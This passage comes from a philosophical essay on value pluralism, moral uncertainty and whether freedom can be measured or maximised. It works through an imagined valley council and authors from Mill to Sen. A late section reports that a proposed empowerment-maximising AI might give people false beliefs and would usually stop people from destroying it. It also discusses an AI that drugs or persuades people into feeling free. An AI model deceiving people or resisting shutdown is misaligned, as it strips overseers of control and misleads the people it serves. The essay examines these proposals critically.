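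Owen's own experiment shows how an experiment can end as an argument for imposing its results. He was a British manufacturer who ran the mill village of New Lanark in the early nineteenth century. He housed, schooled and disciplined his workers, and wanted them to be more productive, less criminal and more generous. He believed that the best government produces the greatest happiness for the greatest number. He taught the villagers his principles from an early age, which made them poor judges of those principles. He concluded that the principles were universal and proposed to apply them to the whole nation from the top down.

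The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposes that a conception of the good must be compelling to the person who holds it, and must help that person explain and resolve a crisis in their own life. This test needs no outside measure. As Schliesser recounts, her example is Mill, whose father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian principles. When Mill later suffered a crisis, he found no remedy in Bentham's theories, so they failed by his own standards.

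Muldoon (2015), in *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, applies the idea to whole societies. He proposes that people justify their political culture through their ability to reject consensus views and try alternatives, rather than through political reasons they all share. This justification is never final, because people keep discovering new ways to live together.

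Both replies show how experience can count against a value standard without the council choosing the measure. But neither gives a way to rank the standards that remain. A contented monk and a contented bather can both pass Anderson's test, and a community that believes it already has the truth will see no merit in Muldoon's endless search.

### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning. The knowledge an economy uses never exists in one place, because each person has some of it. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities are open this week. Planners work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that planners must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot". That person can learn from prices the little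 he needs to know about the rest of the world. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, whether or not they know the cause.

A monist can accept all of this. A council certain that only pleasure matters should still let the growers decide when to pick the fruit, because they know their own trees. But the argument then protects only the choice of means, so the council could still order the monks to plant orchards and leave the details to them. Hayek also conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, so his argument gives little reason to let each household decide for itself whether a well carries cholera.

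Hayek later extended the argument to ends. *The Case for Freedom* (1960), which the Foundation for Economic Education took from his book *The Constitution of Liberty*, holds that nobody knows what another generation will consider good, or who is right when people disagree about it now. The benefits of freedom come from uses that nobody can foresee, so it is no use granting freedom only where we expect good results. Hayek also accepted that if there were omniscient people, "there would be little case for liberty".

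For Hayek, a person's freedom matters mainly because of what it does for others. A freedom that one person in a million uses may be more valuable to society than one that everybody uses. Since nobody can know in advance who that person will be, everybody must have the freedom. But he also thought it better for many people to have full freedom than for everyone to have restricted freedom. A council that could tell who was likely to make discoveries would have less reason to leave the others alone. On this argument, the monks should be free because one of them might turn out to be useful to others.

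We again need a standard for what counts as "useful". Hayek used survival, because groups prosper or disappear partly according to the values they live by. He warned that the fact that a value evolved does not show that we ought to hold it. Yet he also wrote that the decline of groups with the "wrong" beliefs will ultimately decide what is good or bad. A community that prized conquest could meet that standard by destroying its neighbours.

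### When does uncertainty favour freedom?

Doubt alone does not favour leaving people free, because leaving them free may also be a mistake. The choice depends on how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) uses the most popular rule for such choices, which is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours it. To apply the rule, someone multiplies each theory's score for an option by their credence in that theory (their confidence in it, from 0 to 1), adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total.

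Suppose the council is 60% confident in standard A, under which only pleasure counts. Imposing A yields +10 if A is right. If A is wrong, imposing it yields −20, because the valley loses its library and monastery and gains little in return. Leaving everyone free yields +4 either way.

- Imposing A scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Leaving agents free scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.

The council should leave the communities free, even though it thinks A is probably right. But if wrongly imposing A would yield only −2, imposing it has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = 5.2, and the council should impose it.

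More generally, let *p* be the credence in A, *G* the gain from rightly imposing it, *L* the loss from wrongly imposing it, and *F* the value of freedom. Freedom wins when *F* is greater than *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. With a gain of 10 and a value of 4 for freedom, the size of the loss makes a large difference:

| Loss if A is wrong | Score for imposing A at credence 0.6 | Credence above which imposing wins |
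|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4 (a tie) | 0.6 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 0.5 |

So uncertainty favours freedom when the council's credence in its favourite standard is not too high and the loss from wrongly imposing that standard is large compared with the gain from rightly imposing it. Freedom must also turn out tolerably well by every standard the council takes seriously. The example meets this condition because freedom scores +4 even if A is right. If a free valley would be a catastrophe by standard A, scoring −20, then freedom would score 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 4 = −10.4, and imposing A would be the lesser risk even if wrongly imposing it meant a loss of 20.

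Freedom also wins only if the council has no better compromise. Leaving everyone free but subsidising the baths, for example, might score 5 under either standard and beat freedom. The scores must also share a scale. Adding +10 from the pleasure standard to −20 from the monks' standard makes sense only if the council can compare the two, and some philosophers think nobody can. Barrett and Schmidt believe that defenders of the rule have good replies, and mention other methods that treat moral theories as if they were bargaining or voting.

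Mill's point about evidence can change the result. Suppose the scores are for one decade, the council is planning for two, and the loss from error is only 2. Suppose also that a decade of freedom would reveal whether A is right, but a decade of imposing A would not. Imposing A for both decades has an expected score of 5.2 + 5.2 = 10.4. If the council waits, leaving everyone free in the first decade, it scores 4 for that decade. In the second, it imposes A if A has turned out to be right and otherwise leaves everyone free, for an expected score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. The total is 11.6, so waiting is better.

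But the council that waits has a 60% chance of imposing A in the end. If freedom matters only as a way to find the truth, it is no longer useful once the council has found the truth. Mill seems to have accepted a limit of this kind, though a distant one. He thought diversity was good as long as people remained poor at seeing every side of a question.

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, rejects the whole approach. She argues that a person should do what is in fact morally required, whatever their doubts. On this view, if A is true and requires the council to impose it, the council should do so. Otherwise, she argues, a false moral view would excuse the people who hold it. Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, replies that a theory of moral uncertainty need not have such implications. A council that does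 not know which standard is true cannot follow the advice to act on the true one. It still needs some way to choose, and its choice can be sensible given what it knows even if that choice is wrong by the true standard.

### Rawls and the burdens of judgement

Rawls starts from disagreement among people who may each feel certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, nearly all philosophers in this tradition assume that deep disagreement arises from the normal working of human reason under fairly good conditions, and not just from prejudice or self-interest. Rawls called the causes of this disagreement the burdens of judgement. Moral concepts are complex, people have different experiences and evidence, and even people who agree about what matters may weigh it differently. If he was right, better schools and more debate will not make the three communities agree.

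Public reason liberals conclude that governments may enforce only laws that can be justified to every reasonable person. A law requiring everyone to pray fails this test, because the scholars can reasonably reject it. A law to build a flood wall probably passes. Some would count only reasons that all three communities share, such as safety. Others would also count the monks' own reason, that the wall protects a shrine. They also disagree about which laws must pass the test. Rawls applied it to constitutional essentials and basic justice, while the philosopher Jonathan Quong applies it to all laws.

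Disagreement alone does not lead to this conclusion. A utilitarian council could accept that people disagree and still ask which laws would do the most good in a valley where few people are utilitarians. Rawls needs a further premise, which he takes from the idea of citizens as free and equal persons.

Public justification also differs from maximal freedom because it forbids laws that fail its test but doesn't require anyone to enact the laws that pass. If a reasonable taxpayer objects to giving the monks seed and tools, the council may have to withhold the gift, even if it would give the monks more real ability to live as they wish. The test could even block nearly every law, if each reasonable person rejected whatever fell short of their ideal. The philosopher Gerald Gaus avoids this by counting a law as justified to anyone who thinks it better than no law at all.

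### From moral uncertainty to public justification

Barrett and Schmidt ask whether moral uncertainty could provide the missing premise. They call it a false positive when a government enforces a law that the correct moral theory condemns, and a false negative when it fails to enforce a law that the correct theory supports. Rawls and Gaus both hinted that if at least one reasonable person is right about each law, a government that enforces only laws no reasonable person rejects will never produce a false positive.

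Barrett and Schmidt think this is too simple, because such a government will produce more false negatives, and some of those could be terrible. They add considerations about how likely and how serious the errors are:

1. When a reasonable person thinks a law is wrong, there is a significant chance that they are right.
2. Public reason liberals may be right that enforcing such a law is disrespectful or damages trust, and no plausible theory treats public justification as bad in itself.
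3. Many theories include a presumption against coercion, and no plausible theory includes a presumption in favour of it.
4. If the bar is low, few good laws fail the test, and the laws that do fail are ones that some reasonable people consider very bad.

The third consideration helps Galston, whose argument relied on a presumption against coercion that does not follow from pluralism. The council only has to think the presumption might be correct. But if its credence is low, the resulting reason against coercion may be weak.

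The fourth consideration supports compromise more than it supports leaving people alone. Barrett and Schmidt imagine two reasonable people who both think that having no law on some subject would be disastrous. Each has a favourite law that the other considers disastrous, and both find a third law acceptable. If each is as likely as the other to be right, the government should choose the third law, even though it is certainly not the best.

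The argument is harder to defend when people disagree about who matters morally. Suppose a tax on meat would prevent an enormous amount of animal suffering, but some reasonable people reject it because they think animals have no moral status. Factory farms kill more than 100 billion animals a year. Even if the probability that this is wrong is only 5%, the expected number of wrongful deaths is more than 5 billion a year. A government that respected every reasonable objection would risk a disaster on that scale. Such cases are not rare, because laws that protect people in the distant future or in other countries raise the same problem.

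Barrett and Schmidt could avoid the problem by calling anyone who denies that animals matter unreasonable. They decline because serious philosophers hold that view and might be right, and reasonable objections were worth heeding because they might be right. Instead they weaken the principle, so that governments should treat public justification as a weighty consideration that others can override when the stakes are high. An earlier version, *Moral uncertainty and public justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2021), calls this a "pro tanto institutional commitment". The commitment is stronger when more reasonable people object to a law, and when they object more strongly.

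Governments would still follow this as a rule rather than calculate afresh each time. Barrett and Schmidt compare it with a ban on torture, which could be wise even if torture were justified in some extremely rare case, because governments allowed to torture would more often do so without justification. But under the maximal freedom policy, the council may restrict freedom only for the sake of freedom, so it could not restrict freedom to avert a possible moral disaster of another kind, however great.

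### Disagreement about justice

People disagree about justice as well as about the good life. *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* sets out the asymmetry objection, which holds that there is no principled way to let states act on a disputed view of justice while forbidding them to act on a disputed view of the good. If it is right, public reason liberals must either be inconsistent or forbid almost everything that states do.

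The valley's council cannot avoid this by doing nothing. It has to divide 90 units of land, and the communities may disagree about whether to split it equally, by population or by who arrived first. If the council refuses to choose, the strongest community will take what it wants.

Quong rejects the possible reply that reasonable people do not disagree about justice, and gives abortion as a counterexample. He argues instead that disagreements about justice differ in kind from disagreements about the good life. People who disagree about justice can still share basic premises, such as the freedom and equality of citizens, while disagreements about the good life may extend to people's basic premises. *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* disputes this solution, and the valley example suggests a possible reason. Two scholars there can share every premise about the value of knowledge and still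 disagree about how to live, while someone who thinks property belongs to whoever arrived first may share very little with someone who thinks it should be divided by need.

Barrett and Schmidt do not need to distinguish justice from the good life, because they allow uncertainty about both. On their view, a council may impose one division of the land because every division has risks and having none would be worse. But the same reasoning also lets it promote a disputed view of the good life if the stakes are high enough.

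### Does public justification pass its own test?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* also lists self-refutation among the objections to the principle that laws must be justifiable to all reasonable people. Many apparently reasonable people reject that principle. A devout monk, for example, may think God's commands justify a law whether or not the scholars accept them. If governments may rely only on principles that every reasonable person accepts, it seems they may not rely on this one.

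Defenders can say that the test applies to coercive laws, and that a principle of political philosophy is not a law. This removes the formal contradiction. But the council would still use the principle to decide which laws the monk lives under, and he may ask why it can use this disputed principle and not his. Defenders can also count people as reasonable only if they accept certain liberal commitments. The principle then passes the test easily, but this does not answer the monk's objection, and the test protects fewer people.

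Barrett and Schmidt have a better reply, because they do not claim that everyone accepts public justification. A council can doubt the principle and still give it weight, as it does other moral views that might be true. They admit that their own method raises a similar question, since people can also be uncertain about how to act under uncertainty. A defender of maximal freedom could use this reply, but would have to give up the claim that institutions impose no standard of their own. The council would be acting on its own estimates of which views are likely to be true and how much is at stake, and the monk may reject those estimates too.

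## Can freedom be measured well enough to be maximised?

A council that wants to maximise freedom has to know which of two rules leaves people freer. The earlier example simply assumed that each community in the valley had a freedom score of 10 or 16. Rawls once held that institutions should aim at the most extensive liberty, but he gave up the idea after critics asked how anyone would recognise when liberty was most extensive.

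### Rawls and the most extensive liberty

Rawls's first principle, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), required "the most extensive total system" of equal basic liberties. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 that liberties conflict, and that asking which system is most extensive rarely resolves the conflict. Rawls gave the example of rules of order in a debate, which seem to increase liberty because without them everyone talks at once and nobody can follow. Hart answered that the rules take away the liberty to speak whenever one likes and protect the liberty to put a case and be heard. People accept the exchange because they value the second liberty more, though nobody has shown that it is larger.

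The proposal to open the order's woods to everyone raises the same problem. Walkers would gain the liberty to stroll there, while the monks would lose the liberty to pray in silence. The area of the woods does not show which liberty is greater, so the council would have to ask what walking and silence are for and how much each matters.

Onora O'Neill raised a related objection in 1980. One set of liberties is clearly more extensive than another if it contains everything in the other and something more. In all other cases, somebody has to count the liberties, and the count depends on how they are listed. Freedom of movement can be one item, or three if the list separates walking, riding and sailing. There may also be several systems of liberty that cannot be enlarged without removing something. A valley with open woods is one such system and a valley with closed woods is another, so the council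 cannot choose between them by aiming to maximise liberty. That aim would give it a reason to repeal a curfew that protects nobody, but few disputes are that simple.

In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) accepted much of this criticism. He replaced "the most extensive total system" with "a fully adequate scheme" and specified the basic liberties in a list that includes freedom of thought, liberty of conscience, the political liberties and freedom of association. He added that "no priority is assigned to liberty as such".

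Rawls adjusted the listed liberties to one another by asking what they are for. He held that citizens have two moral powers, a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. A liberty's significance depends on how much citizens need it to exercise these powers. Political speech is therefore very significant. The law may forbid libelling a private person, because such libel contributes nothing to public reasoning about justice.

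Rawls insisted that this scheme does not maximise anything, not even the exercise of the two moral powers. Nobody can maximise two things at once, and he saw no sensible way to maximise either power alone. It would be absurd, for example, to try to make people affirm their conception of the good as often as possible, and he thought it would be madness to multiply the situations that call for just action so that people could act justly more often. People also care about particular ends, such as their families and their faith, and not only about exercising their moral powers.

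Rawls's solution is awkward for the maximal freedom policy. He acknowledged that his account rests on a liberal conception of the person. The monks of the contemplative order prize obedience, so they may deny that liberties exist to help people revise their ends. Rawls could accept this limitation because he was looking for principles that suited the public culture of a modern democracy. But the policy forbids the council to impose any value standard. If the council has to decide what freedom is for before it can tell which rule gives more of it, it applies a value standard every time it measures freedom.

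### Traffic lights and churches

Berlin thought people could make rough comparisons of freedom. The European Liberal Forum's *Liberal Read 19 Two Concepts of Liberty by Isaiah Berlin* (2023) quotes his remark that the average subject of the King of Sweden was "a good deal freer" in 1958 than the average citizen of Spain or Albania. In a footnote to his lecture, Berlin listed what such a judgement depends on: how many possibilities are open to a person, how difficult each one is, how important they are in that person's plan of life, how far human acts have closed or opened them, and what value the surrounding society puts on them. The third and fifth of these are judgements of value. He also warned that any count of possibilities would be impressionistic, because they are not separate objects like apples.

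The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that comparisons of freedom go badly wrong without judgements of value. In *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), he imagined a defence of communist Albania as a free country. Albania had banned religion, but Britain probably had many more traffic lights per head. Only a minority of Londoners worshipped in public, while nearly all of them had to stop at traffic lights, often several times a day. Judged by the number of acts restricted, Albania might therefore be the freer country.

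Taylor expected his readers to find this conclusion ridiculous. He explained that religion is central to many people's lives, while a minute's wait at a junction hardly affects anything they care about. We value freedom because we have purposes, and some purposes matter more than others, so judging how free a society is involves judging the significance of what it forbids.

To follow Taylor, the council would have to decide whose view of significance to use. The pleasure group may think closing a chapel is trivial and closing the baths early is an outrage, while the order may think the reverse.

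### Counting combinations of actions

The philosophers Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend the idea of overall freedom, the total amount of freedom a person has. In 1983 Steiner proposed measuring it as *F* / (*F* + *U*), where *F* is the number of actions a person is free to perform and *U* is the number that others prevent. Someone who is free to perform 30 actions and prevented from performing 10 has a score of 0.75.

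Counting single actions misses some losses of freedom. A robber who says "your money or your life" leaves the victim able to keep the money or stay alive, but not both. Carter and Kramer therefore count sets of compossible actions, meaning actions that one person can perform together or in sequence. The robber removes all of the many combinations in which the victim keeps the money and goes on living.

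Counting combinations also weakens Taylor's example. A driver who waits a minute at a red light can still do nearly everything she could otherwise have done that year. An enforced ban on religion removes every combination that includes a service, a baptism or a pilgrimage. Defenders of overall freedom also want to compare whole countries, rather than only the two restrictions Taylor compared. Albania's government also restricted travel, publishing and political opposition, so a full count would very probably show more freedom in Britain.

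But the count still depends on how we divide up actions. Suppose that on a given day a villager can either pray or not pray, and can cross the road in any one of ten minutes. She has 2 × 10 = 20 combinations. A traffic light that is red for five of the ten minutes removes 10 of them, and so does a ban on prayer. Now suppose we distinguish Catholic, Orthodox and Muslim prayer. She then has four religious possibilities, including not praying, and 40 combinations. The traffic light now removes 20 of them and the ban removes 30. The ban counts as worse than the light only because we described prayer more finely, and someone who thinks all prayers are much alike could object.

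Carter's solution is to distinguish actions by where and when they physically take place, whatever people call them. The area of a field does not depend on whether the surveyor works in feet or metres, and the proportion of open actions should likewise be stable if everyone uses the same small units of space and time. This avoids ranking anyone's purposes, but it gives weight to physical differences that nobody cares about, such as which of a thousand spots on a lawn someone stands on. It also gives little weight to some choices that people care about deeply, such as which god to pray to silently, because the movements involved are almost the same.

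### Do worthless options count?

Even if the physical measure works, its defenders have to explain why people should want more of what it measures. Carter argues that freedom has value independently of the particular things people are free to do. Part of his reasoning, which resembles Hayek's, is that nobody knows in advance which options will prove valuable, so having more options in general is useful.

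*The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value* (Pellegrino 2014) illustrates the claim with two communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow, agrees with the Party and is perfectly happy. Rose lives in New York, spends her free time campaigning for communism, and is just as happy. Both do what they most want, yet many people would say that Rose has the better life. The only relevant difference is that she could have done other things. If those other things have no value, her freedom itself seems to be valuable.

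Pellegrino rejects this conclusion with a different comparison. Ludwig is a gifted pianist whose family put him in front of a piano before he understood what it was, and he has never been able to imagine another life. Franz, a poor peasant's son, chose the violin late and became an acclaimed player. Wolfgang has drifted freely from one failed enterprise to the next, and his life is pointless. If only freedom counts, Wolfgang's life is as good as Franz's and better than Ludwig's, but most people would rank Franz's life first and Wolfgang's last.

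His more general objection is that for any set of options that includes something valuable, some larger set of worthless options contains more freedom. If more freedom is always more valuable, a long enough list of worthless options is better than a short list that includes a good one. Pellegrino calls this the "Liberal Repugnant Conclusion".

Carter need not claim that freedom is the only value, so he can agree that Ludwig's music makes up for his lack of choice. He could also avoid the repugnant conclusion by holding that each extra option adds less value than the one before, with an upper limit on the total. But a defender of the maximal freedom policy cannot give either reply, because under that policy the council considers only freedom. The council would have to give up one worthwhile way of life for a large enough number of worthless ones.

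Pellegrino proposes instead that freedom enables other things to have value without adding any itself. On this view, certain activities lose their value when people are forced into them. If he is right, the council has a reason to let people choose how they pray or study, but no reason to add options just to have more of them.

### The theorem of Pattanaik and Xu

In 1990, the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu studied mathematically how to rank finite sets of options by the freedom they offer. *A* ≿ *B* means that set *A* offers at least as much freedom as set *B*, *A* ≻ *B* means that it offers more, and *A* ~ *B* means that the two offer the same. The ranking is transitive, so if *A* ≿ *B* and *B* ≿ *C*, then *A* ≿ *C*. Pattanaik and Xu proposed three axioms.

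1. Indifference between no-choice situations: a person with only one option has no freedom of choice, whatever the option is. For all *x* and *y*, {*x*} ~ {*y*}.
2. Strict monotonicity: two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. For all distinct *x* and *y*, {*x*, *y*} ≻ {*x*}.
3. Independence: adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare. For all *A* and *B*, and every *x* in neither, *A* ≿ *B* if and only if *A* ∪ {*x*} ≿ *B* ∪ {*x*}.

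Each axiom looks reasonable, but the only ranking that satisfies all three is by number of options: *A* ≿ *B* if and only if *A* has at least as many members as *B*.

The proof starts from the first axiom, which gives {*a*} ~ {*c*}. By independence, adding *b* to both gives {*a*, *b*} ~ {*b*, *c*}. Similarly, {*b*} ~ {*d*}, and adding *c* gives {*b*, *c*} ~ {*c*, *d*}. Transitivity then gives {*a*, *b*} ~ {*c*, *d*}, so any two pairs offer the same freedom. Repeating the step shows the same for any two sets of three, then of four, and so on. By strict monotonicity, {*x*, *y*} ≻ {*x*}, and adding further options to both sides shows that a set offers more freedom than the same set with one member removed. Larger sets therefore rank above smaller ones.

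Suppose one young villager can become a scholar or a monk. Another can only pick pears, but may start with the first, second or third row of trees. Under the rule, the pear-picker has more freedom, by three options to two. This result is largely due to independence. Suppose instead that the first villager can only become a scholar and the second can only pick the first row, so that they are equally unfree. If we then offer both of them the second row, the first gains a real alternative and the second gets almost the same option again, but independence requires us to treat these additions as equal.

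### Letting preferences in

Amartya Sen, the economist who also formulated the liberal paradox, objected to the first axiom. He thought it odd to say that a person choosing among three options she finds bad, awful and gruesome is as free as a person choosing among three she finds good, excellent and superb. He held that we cannot judge how much freedom a set of options gives someone without considering what that person has reason to prefer.

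Measuring the monks' freedom by the monks' preferences and the scholars' by the scholars' would not be enough to keep the council neutral, because it would still have to compare the results. If a new road gives the scholars ten options they quite like and takes away one the monks treasure, each community's ranking shows what it gains or loses but not which change is bigger. Preferences can also adapt to confinement. Berlin pointed out that if freedom meant being able to do what one wants, people could become free by getting rid of their desires. By that definition, a monk who had come to want nothing outside his cell would lose no freedom if someone locked him in.

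Pattanaik and Xu later suggested considering all the preferences a reasonable person might have, including those the actual person lacks. The locked door then counts as a loss, because a reasonable person might want to go out. The pear-picker's three rows count for less, since hardly anyone would strongly prefer one row to another. But the council would have to decide which preferences are reasonable, and public reason liberals have found it hard to do that without assuming liberal commitments.

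Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, look for a measure that accounts for both the variety and the quality of options. They give three reasons why counting options is not enough. Some sets contain infinitely many options, so counting cannot tell them apart. Ten ways of walking to work offer less variety than one way of walking and one way of cycling. A person may also have many options but value none of them much.

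Fayard and colleagues describe each option by its scores on several dimensions of welfare, such as life expectancy, nourishment and mobility. Their method ignores any option that is worse than another on at least one dimension and better on none. If someone can already walk to work, the option of going on one leg adds nothing. A value function then rates each remaining option as a whole, and a second function determines how much the lower-rated options contribute to the measure of freedom. At one extreme, only the best option matters, as it would to someone who cares about outcomes and not at all about choosing, while at the other, it matters to have many equally desirable options. An adjustable parameter sets the balance between these extremes.

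Fasting scores lower than eating on nourishment, so if the other scores are equal, the option to fast adds nothing to the measured freedom of a monk who wants to fast. The council could add devotion as a dimension, but then it would be deciding that devotion is part of welfare. The measure is useful for people who already agree on the dimensions, which the three communities do not.

### Power over possible goals

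Two recent papers propose designing an AI system to increase people's power to attain goals, without telling it which goals they have. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, introduce the idea and report a small experiment. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from axioms. Like the maximal freedom policy, the proposed system is supposed to help everyone without judging anyone's ends, and the proposal is precise enough to show where it depends on value choices.

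A goal in these papers is a set of states of the world that someone might want to bring about. For each possible goal, the system estimates the probability that a person would attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay in the later version. The estimate allows for her mistakes and for what other people are likely to do. If *C* is this discounted probability, the person's power in the 2026 paper is

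*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1 that favours reliable options. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. Someone who can attain either of two goals for certain then has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone with four goals, each of which she would attain only half the time, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

Adding options does not always increase power on this measure, because people choose badly from long menus. In a simple model with ζ = 2, the best number of options is about *e*^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. If β is 2, the system should offer about six options.

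When a person is certain to attain any of *k* goals, her power is log₂ *k*, which ranks option sets in the same order as Pattanaik and Xu's rule. The pear-picker therefore scores higher than the would-be scholar again, unless the system's builder treats the three rows as one goal. Heitzig and Potham recognise that the choice of goals and the level of detail in the system's model of the world could lead to what they call "wishful thinking".

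Adding up power across people requires further choices. The 2026 paper defines aggregate power as

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*),

where the sum runs over all people and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the measure protects those with least power. Each person contributes a penalty of 2^(−ξ*I*), which shrinks as their power grows, and aggregate power is higher when the penalties add up to less. Suppose three villagers have two options each, and a new rule would leave one of them with a single option while giving the other two eight options each.

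| | Sum of penalties if ξ = 1 | Sum of penalties if ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two options each | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| One option, eight and eight | 1.25 | 1.03 |

With ξ = 1 the system would favour the new rule. With ξ = 2 it would oppose the rule, however much the other two gained, because the first villager would lose their last choice. Heitzig and Potham grant that some of their axioms may seem extreme, especially in how much inequality of power they rule out, but defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights. This defence is a moral argument, and someone who cared more about total freedom would choose a lower ξ.

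Under the formula, each additional person also lowers aggregate power. Two people with 1 bit each have an aggregate power of 0, while one such person alone has 1. Whoever builds the system must therefore decide whether to include people who have died or are not yet born in the sum. According to the 2026 paper, very large applications would probably raise problems of population ethics, along with the problem of deciding who counts as human. Other parameters determine how much future power matters compared with present power, and how much risk the system may take with either.

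The evidence that such a system would behave well is limited. In the 2025 experiment, a simulated robot shared a small grid with one simulated human, who was behind a locked door. In all five training runs the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people in large environments. They also predict some behaviour that many people would find objectionable. The system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate, and it would usually stop people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, since the effects would occur only when they increased aggregate power. Someone who objects to being deceived for the sake of having more options is relying on a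 value that the measure leaves out.

The 2026 paper also suggests a compromise, in which the system gradually learns what people want and gives more weight to the goals they are likely to have. This would solve the problem of the rows of pears, since few people have strong wishes about them. But it would also bring back the problem with Sen's proposal, because people who had learned to want little would count as having lost little.

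### Asking people how free they feel

A forum post titled *Freedom Is All We Need* proposes a much simpler measure for a future superintelligent AI system. People would occasionally answer the question "How free do you feel?" on a scale from 1 to 10. The system would convert the answers into scores between 0 and 1 and try to maximise their sum, giving somewhat more weight to older people and observing certain restrictions, such as a ban on lying. The post argues that people feel free when they can act on their values, so the feeling sums up all their values, including those they could not list.

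This avoids counting options or choosing dimensions of welfare, because each person applies their own standard. Someone still has to combine the answers, and the post discusses how that could go wrong. A plain sum rewards population growth. An average might give the system a reason to let a person with a low score die of a curable disease, because their death would raise the average. One commenter also worried that people might report how satisfied they are instead of answering the question asked.

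A more serious problem is that feelings of freedom can change while people's options stay the same. A locked door reduces a person's power on Heitzig and Potham's measure even if she doesn't notice it, but it reduces her score here only if she minds. The post discusses whether it might be easier for the system to persuade people that they are free, or to give them drugs or brain implants, than to make them freer. The honesty rule is meant to prevent this, because people could ask whether anyone had drugged them, the system would have to tell the truth, and their scores would fall.

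That safeguard works only for people who think to ask and would mind the answer, and it does nothing about upbringing. If the order's elders raised children to want only silence and obedience, the children might report perfect freedom, even after the elders truthfully explained how they had raised them.

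## What should happen when one agent's freedom limits another's?

If the pleasure group plants an orchard on a field, the scholars cannot keep that field wild for rare plants. The two communities cannot both be free to decide what happens there, so even a council that wants the greatest freedom for everyone has to decide whose freedom to limit. Mill thought that everything that makes life worth living depends on restraining other people's actions, and he called the choice of restraints the principal question in human affairs. He observed that hardly any two ages or countries had answered it alike, yet each thought its own answer self-evident.

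### What counts as harm?

Mill's answer is the harm principle, which allows society to use power over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others". A person's own good, "either physical or moral", is not a sufficient reason. The council may stop the bathers from flooding the scholars' fields, but it may not close the baths to keep the bathers from being idle.

The three communities could all accept this principle and still disagree about most cases, because they disagree about what harm is. The monks may find the music from the baths offensive, and may believe that blasphemy endangers the soul of anyone who hears it, which by their standard is worse than a broken leg. A scholar who thinks animals matter will say that the valley's butcher does harm every day, while the butcher thinks he harms no one. If someone ploughs up the last wild meadow, the scholars may think the valley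 has lost something irreplaceable, even if nobody is worse off by the pleasure group's standard.

Holtug (2002) points out in *The harm principle* that the principle protects very little liberty if any bad effect on a person counts as harm, because almost everything people do upsets someone. He tries narrower definitions based on welfare, including some limited to particular amounts or kinds of welfare, and finds that none produces a plausible principle.

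We could instead count only wrongful effects as harm. Mill leaned this way when he discussed people who take offence at other people's opinions. He thought their feelings had no more weight against the opinion-holder's than a thief's desire for a purse has against the owner's desire to keep it. But we know the thief is in the wrong only because we already know whose purse it is. If the monks had a right to live in a valley without blasphemy, the blasphemer would be in the thief's position. Joseph Raz makes this objection in general terms. Tahzib explains in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* that Raz thinks judgements about harm depend on earlier judgements about rights and duties, so the harm principle can't help us work out what those are.

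*The Hollowness of the Harm Principle* (2004) goes further and calls the principle empty, because advocates can fill it with whatever values they already hold. Public debate gives this some support, since people who once condemned pornography, prostitution and drug use as immoral now often argue that these things harm neighbourhoods. Even *A pluralist case for the harm principle*, which defends the principle, concedes that it is not always easy to tell which laws enforce morality or protect people from themselves, since most laws have several goals.

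The harm principle still has some content, because it rules out one kind of reason for coercion. On any definition of harm to others, the council may not force medicine on a sick man purely for his own sake. But the principle cannot settle a dispute in which each side says that the other is harming it.

### Wishes about other people's lives

One way to narrow the dispute is to distinguish what people want for themselves from what they want for others, which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called personal and external preferences. The monks' wish for silence in their own woods is personal, but their wish that the bathers would stop singing indoors, where no monk can hear them, is external. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, argues that institutions should ignore external preferences because counting them would fail to treat everyone with equal concern and respect.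 The economist John Harsanyi similarly argued that goodwill towards one person, however great, cannot oblige us to help that person hurt another out of spite.

Chang does not exclude a preference merely because it has a moral origin. People who object to pornography on moral grounds may reasonably ask not to encounter it in the street, which is a reason to restrict its public display. Dworkin would also discount personal preferences that depend on moral views. Chang replies that a planner who discounted these preferences would have a reason to stop environmentalists from recycling, because the planner would ignore the satisfaction they get from it.

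This deals fairly well with offence and private blasphemy, but much less well with animals and wilderness. The scholar who opposes the butcher is concerned about the animals, not about having a nicer valley to live in. The council can dismiss her objection as an external preference only if it has already decided that animals are not among the "others" whom the harm principle protects.

### Rights that never conflict

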